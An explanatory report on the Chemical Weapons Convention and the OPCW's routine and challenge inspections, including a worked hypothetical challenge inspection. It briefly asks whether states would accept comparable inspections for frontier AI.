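# Why States Accepted Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Whether They Would for Frontier AI

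## What did states agree to when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty, opened for signature in 1993, by which 193 states have given up chemical weapons and agreed to let international inspectors check that they have. The inspectors regularly visit ordinary chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can also have them sent at short notice to any place on the other's territory, including army bases and companies' research laboratories. Governments normally keep foreigners out of both, to protect military secrets and to keep companies' formulas and processes from competitors abroad. Almost every government joined anyway, and their reasons bear on whether states would accept comparable limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

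### Background and membership

Large-scale gas warfare began in April 1915, when German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, and both sides used chlorine, phosgene and other agents until the end of the First World War. In 1925 governments agreed on the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. The Protocol still allowed states to stockpile gas, and several did. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development*, a commentary on the later treaty, the Protocol also covered only international armed conflicts, so a government that gassed rebels at home did not break it. Many states had joined with reservations, which for the United States reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use gas first.

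The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, adopted the text of a much wider ban on 3 September 1992, according to OPCW's *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). The first states signed on 13 January 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's list, and the Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. A country has to ratify the treaty, or accede to it later, because signing alone does not make it a State Party, the treaty's term for a state that has joined and must obey the rules.

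Membership reached 193 on 16 June 2018, when the Convention took effect for the State of Palestine, and has stayed there. The North Africa Post's *Morocco Takes Part in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons* (2026) gave the same figure after the members' annual meeting in November 2026. Four states remain outside. Israel signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature but has never ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified it. OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) suggests that relations with the four vary a good deal. Israel sent six observers to the members' conference in 2024 and its ambassador addressed the meeting, while North Korea did not formally answer any attempt at contact.

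### What the Convention bans

The central promises are in Article I of the convention. Each State Party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. It may not make military preparations to use them, which the US government interprets as ruling out planning and training. It also may not help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. It must destroy the chemical weapons it has, any it abandoned in another member's territory, and the factories that made them. It also agrees not to use riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, though its police may still use them.

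Members agreed "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, so a member that suffers a gas attack may not reply with gas, even if the attacker never joined the treaty. States that had kept stockpiles to deter such attacks had to give up that deterrent while some possible enemies stayed outside the treaty. They kept the right to defend themselves by other means, including by developing and producing protection against chemical weapons.

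A new State Party has 30 days to submit a declaration of its weapons, production sites and relevant chemicals. The original members had to begin destroying their weapons within two years of the treaty's entry into force and finish within ten, by April 2007. Each state pays for the destruction of its own weapons and, unless the members' governing council decides otherwise, for the inspectors who watch. A state may leave out of its declaration weapons that it buried on its own land before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

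These promises required some governments to give up large numbers of weapons and production facilities. Members declared a total of 72,304 tons of chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. The United States was the last declared possessor to finish destroying its stockpile, in July 2023, sixteen years after the treaty's original deadline. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities, and they have since destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use.

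### The general purpose criterion

A ban on chemical weapons has to define them. A list of forbidden poisons would be simple to apply, but a chemist could evade it by inventing a new one. A list would also work poorly for chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, because armies used them in the First World War and industry now uses them in large quantities.

Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient that could be used to make one) is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is one whose chemical action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* gives the test of intent its usual name, the general purpose criterion, and calls the test of type and quantity the principle of consistency.

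Permitted purposes come under four heads:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a means of fighting, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Under the convention, several tonnes of chlorine at a waterworks are not a weapon, because the purpose is peaceful and the amount is about what a waterworks needs. The same chlorine, chemically unchanged, becomes a weapon once someone intends to drop it on a town. Sarin, a nerve agent, has almost no civilian use, but a laboratory may hold a small quantity to test gas masks. It could not justify holding tonnes for that purpose, because no mask-testing programme needs that much.

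The definition covers agents that nobody had invented in 1993, as the drafters intended, according to the US government's commentary. But it is hard to enforce because inspectors cannot observe purpose directly. They can measure a tank's contents and compare them with the plant's sales, so in practice much of the evidence about intent has to come from the test of type and quantity.

The Convention's three Schedules list toxic chemicals and precursors, ordered by the risk they pose and how much civilian use they have. These lists largely determine what a state must declare and where inspectors go, but the ban also covers any unlisted chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon.

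Munitions and other devices specifically designed to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons. An empty gas shell therefore counts, and a state cannot evade the treaty by storing shells and their filling separately. Ordinary artillery and aircraft do not count, although they could deliver gas. Without that limit, the treaty would have required armies to scrap most of their guns.

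### The organisation in The Hague

To carry out the treaty, its members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. Every member sits in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. The Conference adopts the budget and elects the Executive Council, a governing body of 41 states.

The Council's 41 members serve two-year terms. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Eastern Europe five, and Western Europe and other states ten. The remaining seat rotates between Asia and Latin America. Normally, 16 of the 41 seats go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. This gives countries whose companies are inspected often a secure place on the body that supervises the inspectors. Substantive decisions generally need the votes of two thirds of all members,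 or 28.

The Council is made up of governments, and one under suspicion can hold a seat. Sudan won a seat in 2024, and the Council is now examining allegations that the Sudanese army used chemical weapons. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that Sudan will be off the Council from May 2027, after the Conference approved a list of African states that did not include it.

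The third organ is the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff, which includes the inspectors. A Director-General leads it for a four-year term, renewable once; the current one is the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. They establish facts and report any doubts they cannot resolve with the state concerned. The Council and the Conference then decide how to respond. The Council can ask a state to correct the problem by a given date, and in grave and urgent cases it brings the matter to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. Article VIII, which sets out the Council's powers, does not authorize it to impose penalties itself.

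The OPCW checks compliance on site in three ways. In a routine inspection, its inspectors visit a declared site to see whether the declaration is accurate, and the visit implies no accusation. In a challenge inspection, they go at short notice to any site, declared or not, because one State Party suspects another of a breach. No state has yet requested a challenge inspection. In an investigation of alleged use, inspectors collect evidence after a report that someone has used chemical weapons.

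Members also agreed to pay the OPCW's costs, on a scale adapted from the one used for United Nations dues. A state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote unless the Conference makes an exception. Late payment can do serious damage well before then. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid.

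### Limits on the state and limits on its people

Article I is an example of self-constraint, in which a state accepts binding limits on its own conduct. In 1993, most chemical weapons belonged to armies commanded by the governments that gave up the right to own them.

Article VII requires each State Party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids states to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal law. The law must also cover the state's own nationals when they act abroad. Each government has to name a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW, and to report what laws it has passed.

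Few governments want private groups to own nerve gas, so the duty to prosecute such groups mostly requires the effort of writing and enforcing a law. Article I, by contrast, removes an option that a government might one day want for itself, perhaps in the middle of a war. A state's readiness to accept the duty to prosecute is therefore weak evidence that it would give up such an option.

States have not always been better at keeping the easier duty. According to the OPCW's background paper, 14 of the 24 states in and around the Middle East have comprehensive laws to implement the Convention, five have partial ones and five have none. Of the five with none, two are not members and three have joined but not yet passed any such law. These figures cover only one region, but they suggest that a government may neglect a duty it has no reason to oppose.

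Breaches of Article I are rarer and far more serious. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of declared chemical agents. President Bashar al-Assad still kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The Secretariat could never confirm that Syria had declared everything.

Such cases are the reason for having inspectors, but inspections also have a sovereignty cost, which is the control over its territory, secrets or decisions that a state gives up by accepting a rule or an inspection. A promise not to own chemical weapons, without inspections, limits a government's decisions but doesn't expose its secrets. When foreign inspectors can check that promise, the government also loses some control over who enters its bases and what they see there. The negotiators tried to limit this loss of control. The OPCW must use the least intrusive methods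 that will still do the job, and a state under challenge inspection may shield sensitive installations and secrets unrelated to the treaty.

Article VI extends the burden to private business, since it requires states to let inspectors into chemical plants that have no connection with any army. These inspections help to show that a company is not diverting its chemicals, and they make it harder for a government to hide a weapons programme inside a civilian factory.

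Earlier treaties combined fewer of these elements. The Geneva Protocol banned states from using chemical weapons in war but not from possessing them, and it provided for no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further by banning possession, but it also lacked an effective system of checks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for inspections but lets a small group of states keep the weapons that the rest renounce. The chemical treaty applies the same ban to every member. Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, judge that its monitoring reaches deeper into private industry than any arrangement before it or since.

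Proposed rules for AI divide along the same line, which makes the Convention a useful comparison. A misuse rule would require governments to prohibit private persons or groups from using AI to cause serious harm, roughly as Article VII does for chemical weapons. A loss-of-control limit would restrict the development of systems that their developers might be unable to control. It would apply to states as well as companies, so a government that accepted one would be limiting itself, as the Convention's members did under Article I.

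## How do routine inspections of chemical plants work?

Each year every State Party tells the OPCW which plants on its territory made or handled certain chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors then check some of those plants. The rules, set out in Article VI and the verification annex of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, are strictest for chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, and looser for those that industry makes by the thousand tonnes.

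### Which plants must a government declare?

Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no civilian use, such as the nerve agent VX. A State Party may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. It has to make most of what it needs at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, a limit that would make it hard to produce enough for an army.

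Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that can be converted to mustard agent in one chemical step. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics.

Governments must also declare many plants that make no listed chemical. These plants make what the treaty calls discrete organic chemicals, which are roughly individual carbon compounds that a chemist can identify by name and structure, such as methanol. The UK government's *OPCW Inspection Guidance* (2016) explains that such plants matter because their equipment is versatile. The treaty sets a lower declaration threshold for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard contains sulfur. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

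| Type of chemical | Example | Government must declare | OPCW can inspect | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | VX | Any production, except research and medical laboratories making under 100 g a year | Every declared facility | 24 hours | Set by the Secretariat |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Over 1 tonne a year | Over 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
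| Unscheduled organic | Methanol | Over 200 tonnes (30 with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine) | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A few Schedule 2 chemicals have much lower thresholds than thiodiglycol. For BZ, an incapacitating agent, a government must declare anything over 1 kg, and inspections start at 10 kg. The Schedule 3 rules cover only producers, but the Schedule 2 rules also cover plants that process or consume a chemical, so an ink factory that uses enough thiodiglycol has to accept inspectors.

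### One plant, from declaration to final report

Suppose a company makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells most of it to ink manufacturers. Its government must send the OPCW a forecast of the plant's production at least 60 days before each year begins, and the actual figures within 90 days after the year ends. If the company later adds a production run to its plans, the government must report it at least five days before the run starts.

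The declaration covers the plant's owner and address, the building that houses the production line, the line's capacity, and whether it can also make other things. It also lists the amounts the site made, used, imported and exported. The government must say whether the thiodiglycol went into products made on site, to buyers at home, or to particular foreign countries. Those countries have to be members, because the treaty forbids trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it.

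A newly declared plant of this size gets its first inspection within a year. During that visit, the inspectors assess the site's risk based on how toxic its chemicals are, how much it stores, and how easily someone could convert the equipment to produce a weapons agent and fill munitions with it. They also draft a facility agreement, in which the OPCW and the government set how often inspectors will return, how thorough they will be, and what procedures they will follow. The two sides have 90 days to conclude the agreement, unless they agree they do not need one.

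The company cannot predict when the next inspection team will come. According to the OPCW's 2014 fact sheet *Three Types of Inspections*, the Secretariat picks the plant from a confidential long-term schedule. The inspectors read the plant's earlier declarations and reports, test and pack their equipment, and draft a plan. The Director-General signs their mandate, and the Secretariat notifies the government at least 48 hours before the inspectors reach the plant.

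Officials meet the team at the airport and check its equipment against a list that the member states have approved. They have 12 hours to get the inspectors to the site. Managers there can take up to three hours to describe the plant, its safety rules and anything they consider confidential before the inspection begins.

The inspectors must establish that nobody is making mustard or any other Schedule 1 chemical on the site, that the thiodiglycol figures match the declaration, and that none of the thiodiglycol has gone to a forbidden use. They follow the material from where the raw materials arrive, along the feed lines, to the reaction vessels, which they view from the outside. Then they go to the storage tanks and the waste treatment area. They can interview staff and ask for samples and photographs. The facility agreement governs what they may see of the rest of the site. Without one,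 the government can use managed access, a set of rules for shielding unrelated secrets.

Much of the work resembles a stock audit. If a plant made 40 tonnes, sold 33 and added two to its stocks, five tonnes are unaccounted for. The explanation may be innocent, such as a spoiled batch, and inspectors can look for it in the plant's records and in the area where substandard product is handled.

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team discusses its preliminary findings with the plant's managers and government officials. In India, the team leader and an official both sign a copy, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors have ten days from the end of the inspection to draft a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance and how well the government cooperated. The government can attach comments, and the Director-General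 receives the final report within 30 days. If the Director-General has no further questions, a closure letter ends the process.

Inspectors at a phosgene plant stay for one day instead of four, and they see company records only if the government agrees that this would help. They mainly check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. If a plant makes only unscheduled chemicals, the government can limit access even to the production line.

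### How the OPCW chooses which plants to visit

The Secretariat decides how often to return to a Schedule 2 plant based on the risk it found on the first visit. It chooses Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants at random, typically by computer. It weights the draw to spread inspections fairly around the world and to reflect what it knows about each site.

No plant in these three groups can receive more than two routine inspections a year. Each country also has a combined annual limit for its Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants, which is three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 of these sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year. The formula reaches 20 at 340 sites, so a country with 2,000 sites also receives no more than 20. Its average plant would have at most a 1 per cent chance of being inspected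 in a given year, compared with 8 per cent in the country with 100 sites. The limit protects countries with big chemical industries from a heavy burden, but it also means that inspectors visit the smallest share of plants in the countries that have the most.

### How the OPCW protects company secrets

Inspectors do not need to know a chemical company's catalysts, yields or customers' names. The treaty restricts what information leaves the plant and what other governments can learn from the OPCW. Any member can ask for a list of declared Schedule 2 sites and the chemicals they handle, but the list leaves out each plant's capacity, how much it made and what for. For Schedule 3 chemicals, a government gives the OPCW only a range for the amount, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

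The OPCW classifies its confidential information as restricted, protected or highly protected. India's National Authority treats both the preliminary findings and the final report as highly protected.

Inspectors analyse chemical samples with a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture into its components and identifies each one from the pattern of its fragments. An inspector who saw the full results could learn a good deal about a company's process from the impurities and by-products alone. The OPCW therefore uses "blinded" instruments, whose software compares the sample with a restricted database and shows inspectors only whether a chemical relevant to the treaty is present.

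Blinding the instruments protects companies but limits what inspectors can detect. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who advised his country's negotiators, discusses this trade-off in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's book. At the time, the database held only scheduled chemicals and the products they break down into, so a blinded instrument could not have identified a new, unlisted poison. The OPCW's scientific advisers recommended adding some unscheduled chemicals that could serve as weapons. Mathews also found that inspectors relied on sampling less than the negotiators had expected, because the equipment was heavy, expensive to transport and slow to set up, and first inspections did not require it.

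The early record on confidentiality was good. In 2002 the OPCW's security office received three reports of minor breaches of procedure, and none of the breaches disclosed confidential information inside or outside the Secretariat. This was the organisation's own count for a single year. It could include only breaches that somebody noticed, so it might have missed an inspector who memorised a process and later described it to a competitor. Still, member states reviewing the treaty in 2003 were worried enough about excessive secrecy to encourage the Secretariat and governments to classify less.

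### How many inspections take place

Mathews reports that members approved 132 industry inspections for 2003: 16 at Schedule 1 facilities, 38 at Schedule 2 plants, 18 at Schedule 3 plants and 60 at plants making unscheduled chemicals. The total for 2002 was also 132, but with 42 inspections at Schedule 3 plants and 32 at plants making unscheduled chemicals.

Members made this change after the OPCW's scientific advisers concluded that new technology mattered most at the unscheduled plants. The Secretariat had found that some of these plants made chemicals structurally related to Schedule 1 agents and had flexible equipment and good containment. Pakistan objected that inspections of relatively harmless chemicals should not displace inspections of the listed ones. The advisers' conclusion is supported by Iraq's weapons programme in the 1980s, which used several plants of the Schedule 3 and unscheduled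 types. But members had declared more than 4,000 unscheduled plants that were open to inspection, so at 60 inspections a year, inspectors would have needed over 65 years to visit each one once.

Between 1997 and early 2003, about 85 per cent of inspection resources went to chemical weapons and the factories that had made them, leaving little for industry. One reason was that the United States and Russia never concluded a planned agreement to monitor each other's destruction of weapons, which left the job to the OPCW. Members also interpreted the treaty as requiring inspectors to be present continuously while a state destroyed its weapons. Mathews, who had taken part in the negotiations, understood the text to require only that instruments monitor the destruction continuously.

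By June 2014 inspectors had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. American stockpile destruction, which had taken up the most inspector time, ended in 2023, but the OPCW has not used the freed time to inspect more plants. It planned 200 industry inspections for 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), and had carried out 154 of them in 37 countries by early October. Of the 50 carried out after the Council's July session, 28 were at unscheduled plants, 17 at Schedule 2 plants, three at Schedule 3 plants and two at Schedule 1 facilities.

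In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed a budget that provides for a return to 241 inspections in 2027. But the OPCW may not have the money to carry them out. In October 2025 its Director-General warned that it would use up its reserve fund by the end of the month, and that late payments by major contributors might then force it to cut back on inspections.

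### What routine inspections cannot find

Some dangerous chemicals fall outside the system by design. A plant that makes only chlorine gets no routine inspections, even though the gas has been used as a weapon, because chlorine is not on any of the Schedules and, with no carbon, is not an organic chemical. Governments must declare which riot control agents they hold, but they don't have to let inspectors check. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) also warned that new science allows people to make toxic chemicals that escape verification. Members can add such chemicals to the Schedules, but they first did so only in 2020, when they listed the Novichok nerve agents.

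Inspectors also depend on governments to tell them which plants exist. Only 36 per cent of the first declarations arrived on time, according to Mathews, and about a quarter of members had still not sent one at the end of 1999. Many declarations were also incomplete. The Secretariat has tried to fill the gaps by comparing declarations with published information about chemical production.

That may catch a commercial plant that an official overlooked, but a government that wants to hide a weapons factory can leave it off the list, and routine inspectors have no right to look for it. Their visits do make it riskier to produce weapons inside a declared plant. A government that wants to cheat has to build or convert a separate site and keep it secret, which is probably more expensive.

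Syria's former government kept sites secret. After it fell in December 2024, inspectors gained much better access and concluded that it had deliberately left important parts of its weapons programme out of its declaration. More than 100 locations may have played a part in the programme, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), and by March 2026 the Secretariat had visited 20 since the previous spring. While the old government was in power, any other member could have requested a challenge inspection of a site it suspected, but none did.

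## How does a challenge inspection work, hour by hour?

A State Party can request a challenge inspection without first proving its case, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention entitles the accuser to an inspection "anywhere without delay", including at places abroad that the accused state controls. Part X of the Convention's verification annex sets a deadline for almost every step.

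There is no real challenge inspection to go by, so the procedure is easiest to follow through an invented case. Twenty-eight experts from eight countries worked through one in Washington in May 2002, and *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) contains the scenario and a summary of their discussion. In the scenario, the United States suspects the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon (D.I.R.E.) of making chemical weapons at the Chamberlain Facility, a state-owned complex of about 50 structures that produces farm chemicals and light machinery. D.I.R.E. has not declared any chemical weapons or any of Chamberlain's plants.

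The American evidence is suggestive but weak. A paediatrician who had worked in D.I.R.E. met a man from Chamberlain who told her a plant there was making gas for war. American intelligence intercepted a phone call in which two managers argued about a shortage of ingredients, one of which can be used to make nerve agents, for a Ministry of Defence order. Infrared images show unusual activity at night.

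| Step | Treaty limit | In the scenario (July 2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Request reaches the OPCW | None | Monday 1st, 7:45 am |
| Executive Council can stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of the request | Until 7:45 pm on Monday |
| Accused state learns which site | At least 12 hours before the team lands | Tuesday 2nd, 4:00 am |
| Team lands | As soon as possible | Tuesday, 5:00 pm |
| Accused state starts recording vehicles that leave | Within 12 hours of landing | By 5:00 am on Wednesday 3rd |
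| Team reaches the site's perimeter | Within 36 hours of landing | Thursday 4th, about 2:00 am |
| Team gets inside | Within 108 hours of landing | Sunday 7th, 5:00 am |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more | Wednesday 10th, 5:00 pm |
| Final report | Within 30 days of the end | By 9 August |

### The request and the vote

The United States could have started by asking D.I.R.E. for an explanation. Under Article IX, a government has ten days to answer such a question. The Executive Council can also put the question on a member's behalf and, if the answer is poor, call for a group of experts to examine the available information. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) reports that some members have now taken this milder course with Sudan. States "should" try to clear up their doubts this way where possible, but they don't have to. The workshop's experts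 thought that many governments would take offence at a challenge made without private talks first, but that talks would warn a guilty state and give it time to remove evidence.

A state requesting a challenge inspection must name the country to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), and the size and type of the site. It must also state which treaty rules that country may have broken and how, and give "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The requesting state also names an observer it wants to send with the inspectors.

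The treaty sets no standard of proof, and the accuser need not reveal its sources. In the scenario, the inspectors' mandate mentions only a report by an American citizen and some photographs, so the United States has apparently withheld the intercepted phone call. The experts thought such caution sensible, because whatever the Council learns goes to its members' governments and probably leaks. The accuser can also wait to give the exact location until shortly before the OPCW has to pass it on. The Americans send it at 3:45 on Tuesday morning, and D.I.R.E. receives it 15 minutes later.

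The Secretariat starts preparing as soon as it has a valid request. Meanwhile, the Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41.

The Council can vote only to block an inspection, so if it fails to meet in time, the inspection goes ahead. Because the threshold for blocking counts all members, not just those voting, an absence or abstention helps the accuser as much as a vote against blocking. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, which also makes blocking harder if either sits on the Council.

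In the scenario, the United States is on the Council and D.I.R.E. is not, which leaves 40 possible votes. The inspection goes ahead if any ten of those members vote against a block, abstain or stay away. If the other nine Western members all supported the United States, a block would need the votes of all 31 remaining members, which in 2002 included Japan and Poland as well as Cuba and Iran. The experts called this extremely unlikely. They also doubted that all the delegates could get instructions in 12 hours, since many worked in Brussels and not in The Hague.

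### From the airport to the perimeter

The Director-General chooses the inspectors, who may not be nationals of either the accusing or the accused state. The OPCW has no aircraft, and in the scenario the flights to D.I.R.E. are nearly full, so it sends four inspectors on Tuesday and the other 26 on Wednesday with the equipment. The early arrival is useful because most of the treaty's deadlines run from the moment the team lands.

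A delay before the team lands pushes back everything else. The treaty requires the team to arrive "in the minimum time possible" but gives no number of hours. Many members have not made the arrangements needed for a quick start, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry, although the treaty obliges them to. Twenty had sent no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 107 had no radio frequencies on record for the team to use. But the Secretariat keeps equipment ready and trains for these missions. In December 2024, ten people practised setting up its mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic.

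Once the advance team has landed, the two sides have to settle the site's boundary. The accuser has already proposed one, called the requested perimeter, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The accused state can accept it or propose another within 24 hours of the landing. The alternative has to enclose the whole requested area, so the accused state can only enlarge the site. It may do so to keep inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait, but a larger site also gives them more ground to search.

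D.I.R.E. proposes a wider perimeter that includes a highway, a railway bed and a river. The OPCW accepts within an hour, asking only that the perimeter extend to the other bank of the river. D.I.R.E. still won't let the advance team leave the airport until the other inspectors have arrived and officials have examined all the equipment. That takes until nine on Wednesday evening, and Chamberlain is five hours away by road. The inspectors reach Chamberlain 33 hours after the first of them landed, three hours before the deadline.

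If they had still disagreed about the perimeter, D.I.R.E. would have had to take the team to its own proposed perimeter. The two sides could then have argued there for up to 72 hours, after which D.I.R.E.'s perimeter would have become final. The 36 hours for the journey and the 72 for the argument add up to 108, the deadline for letting the inspectors in, so a dispute about the perimeter cannot keep them out any longer. Whichever perimeter is used, the accused state must still give access to the area that the accuser originally asked for.

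These limits apply to undeclared sites such as Chamberlain. The treaty allows much less delay at declared weapons sites and many declared chemical plants. The team must reach the perimeter there within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before it goes in can last no more than three hours.

### What inspectors can do while they wait

Someone could remove evidence before the inspectors get in, so from 12 hours after they land, the accused state has to record all vehicles that leave the requested area, using traffic logs, photographs or video. The OPCW regarded this self-monitoring as "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker, since the accused state is reporting on itself. If it wants to look cooperative, the state can let a few inspectors go to the exits early, but it doesn't have to.

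When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over monitoring of the exits. They can log and film the traffic and check departing vehicles, although the accused state can limit how much they see. They have no right to search people or private cars leaving the site, or anything entering it. During one practice inspection at a commercial plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums.

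The team may also work in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the perimeter. Here it can take samples of air, soil and waste water, wipe surfaces for residues, and point monitoring instruments towards the site. D.I.R.E.'s wider perimeter puts part of this band on the public highway and the railway. The inspectors post pairs at the active gates, and others on a bridge overlooking the fence along the river.

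The people who run the site then brief the inspectors, with a map that shows every structure. D.I.R.E. gives this briefing from 3:00 to 5:00 am on Thursday, and half of it is about safety. At the end, its officials announce that the team may enter at 5:00 am on Sunday, 108 hours after landing.

The treaty requires access "as soon as possible", with 108 hours as the outer limit, so an accused state that waits out the whole period for no reason is arguably breaking the rule. But the US Department of Defense considered the 108 hours an absolute right, which others disputed, according to the workshop's record. An honest government might need much of that time to find out who owns the site, obtain a proper map and put away secrets unrelated to the accusation.

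### Managed access

Once inside, the team has 84 consecutive hours, including nights. The experts expected each inspector to spend eight hours of every 24 inspecting, eight writing and supporting the others, and eight resting. On that schedule, only about ten of the 30 inspectors are inspecting at any moment. The complex has about 50 structures, and the team must also keep watching the gates.

The inspectors have a right to enter the site but not to see everything in it. They negotiate with the accused state over which places they enter, what they examine there and whether they take samples. The treaty calls this managed access, and it gives examples of what the accused state may do to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons:

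- take sensitive papers out of offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals, or the products they break down into, are present
- ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings or rooms instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into a particular area.

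In return, the accused state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. An army that has put a sheet over a radar set might lift one corner to show there is no chemical reactor underneath. It might let inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway. At a company's pilot plant, where a new process may be valuable to competitors, one inspector could walk through while the rest of the team waits at the door. Britain had tested such methods at its own government sites, and its officials concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access.

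The accused state is only required to try to resolve the suspicion, so it can meet this duty and still leave the inspectors unconvinced. The inspectors may not record information that is clearly irrelevant to the suspicion.

D.I.R.E. uses these rules to give the inspectors as little as it can. On Monday the team discovers that the complex's roughly 600 workers have orders to stay home. Officials say this will make it easier to move around, but it leaves only the manager to interview, and the inspectors lose time at several buildings because nobody can find the keys.

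On Tuesday the inspectors ask to see the research laboratory. Officials cite confidential government work and let them into five of its 15 rooms, chosen at random by room number. All five are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it, but the officials refuse because it was not among the rooms drawn.

Random selection works well when a violation would be spread over many similar places. If five of the 15 rooms held something forbidden, a random choice of five would include at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time. If only one room did, the inspectors would miss it two times out of three. Several of the experts said the method suited rows of identical storage bunkers better than a laboratory. They thought the team should have walked through the whole building with the doors open and then selected five rooms itself. The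 treaty seems to support them, since it refers to inspectors selecting buildings "of their choice" and applies the same principle inside a building.

Sampling is slow. The inspectors need four to six hours to set up their laboratory. The Secretariat estimated that in one inspection they could analyse at most two samples of soil or wiped residue, two or three of liquids, and one or two of waste water. That is at most seven samples for the whole of Chamberlain. To be fairly sure of having results before they leave, they need to collect the samples in the first 36 hours, at least 48 hours before the inspection ends.

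On Wednesday, the last day, the team asks to sample some drums that seem to contain chemical waste. D.I.R.E. refuses, but offers waste water from the treatment plant if the inspectors use blinded instruments. The analysis finds no Schedule 1 chemicals, but this is weak evidence of innocence because the plant also treats waste from other factories in the area. Blinding also weakens the evidence, because at the most restrictive of the five levels an analyst cannot tell which Schedule 1 chemical the instrument has matched, or even whether the instrument is working properly. The experts suggested that inspectors instead offer to do the analysis openly, with the accused state's officials watching.

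### Constitutional and territorial limits

Some countries' constitutions protect private property against searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, forbids unreasonable searches and requires "probable cause" for a warrant. Unless the treaty allowed for this, a government whose courts refused a warrant would have to break either its constitution or the treaty.

Part X therefore requires the accused state to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations it has regarding property rights or searches and seizures. The clause on constitutional obligations was in the treaty largely because the United States insisted on it. In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's book, Masahiko Asada, a Japanese professor of international law, reads the clause to mean that a government that cannot get a warrant in time does not break the treaty by giving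 less than full access. The government must still offer the inspectors some other way to settle their doubts, and it may not use the clause to hide a violation. Asada was unsure how well the ban on hiding violations would work.

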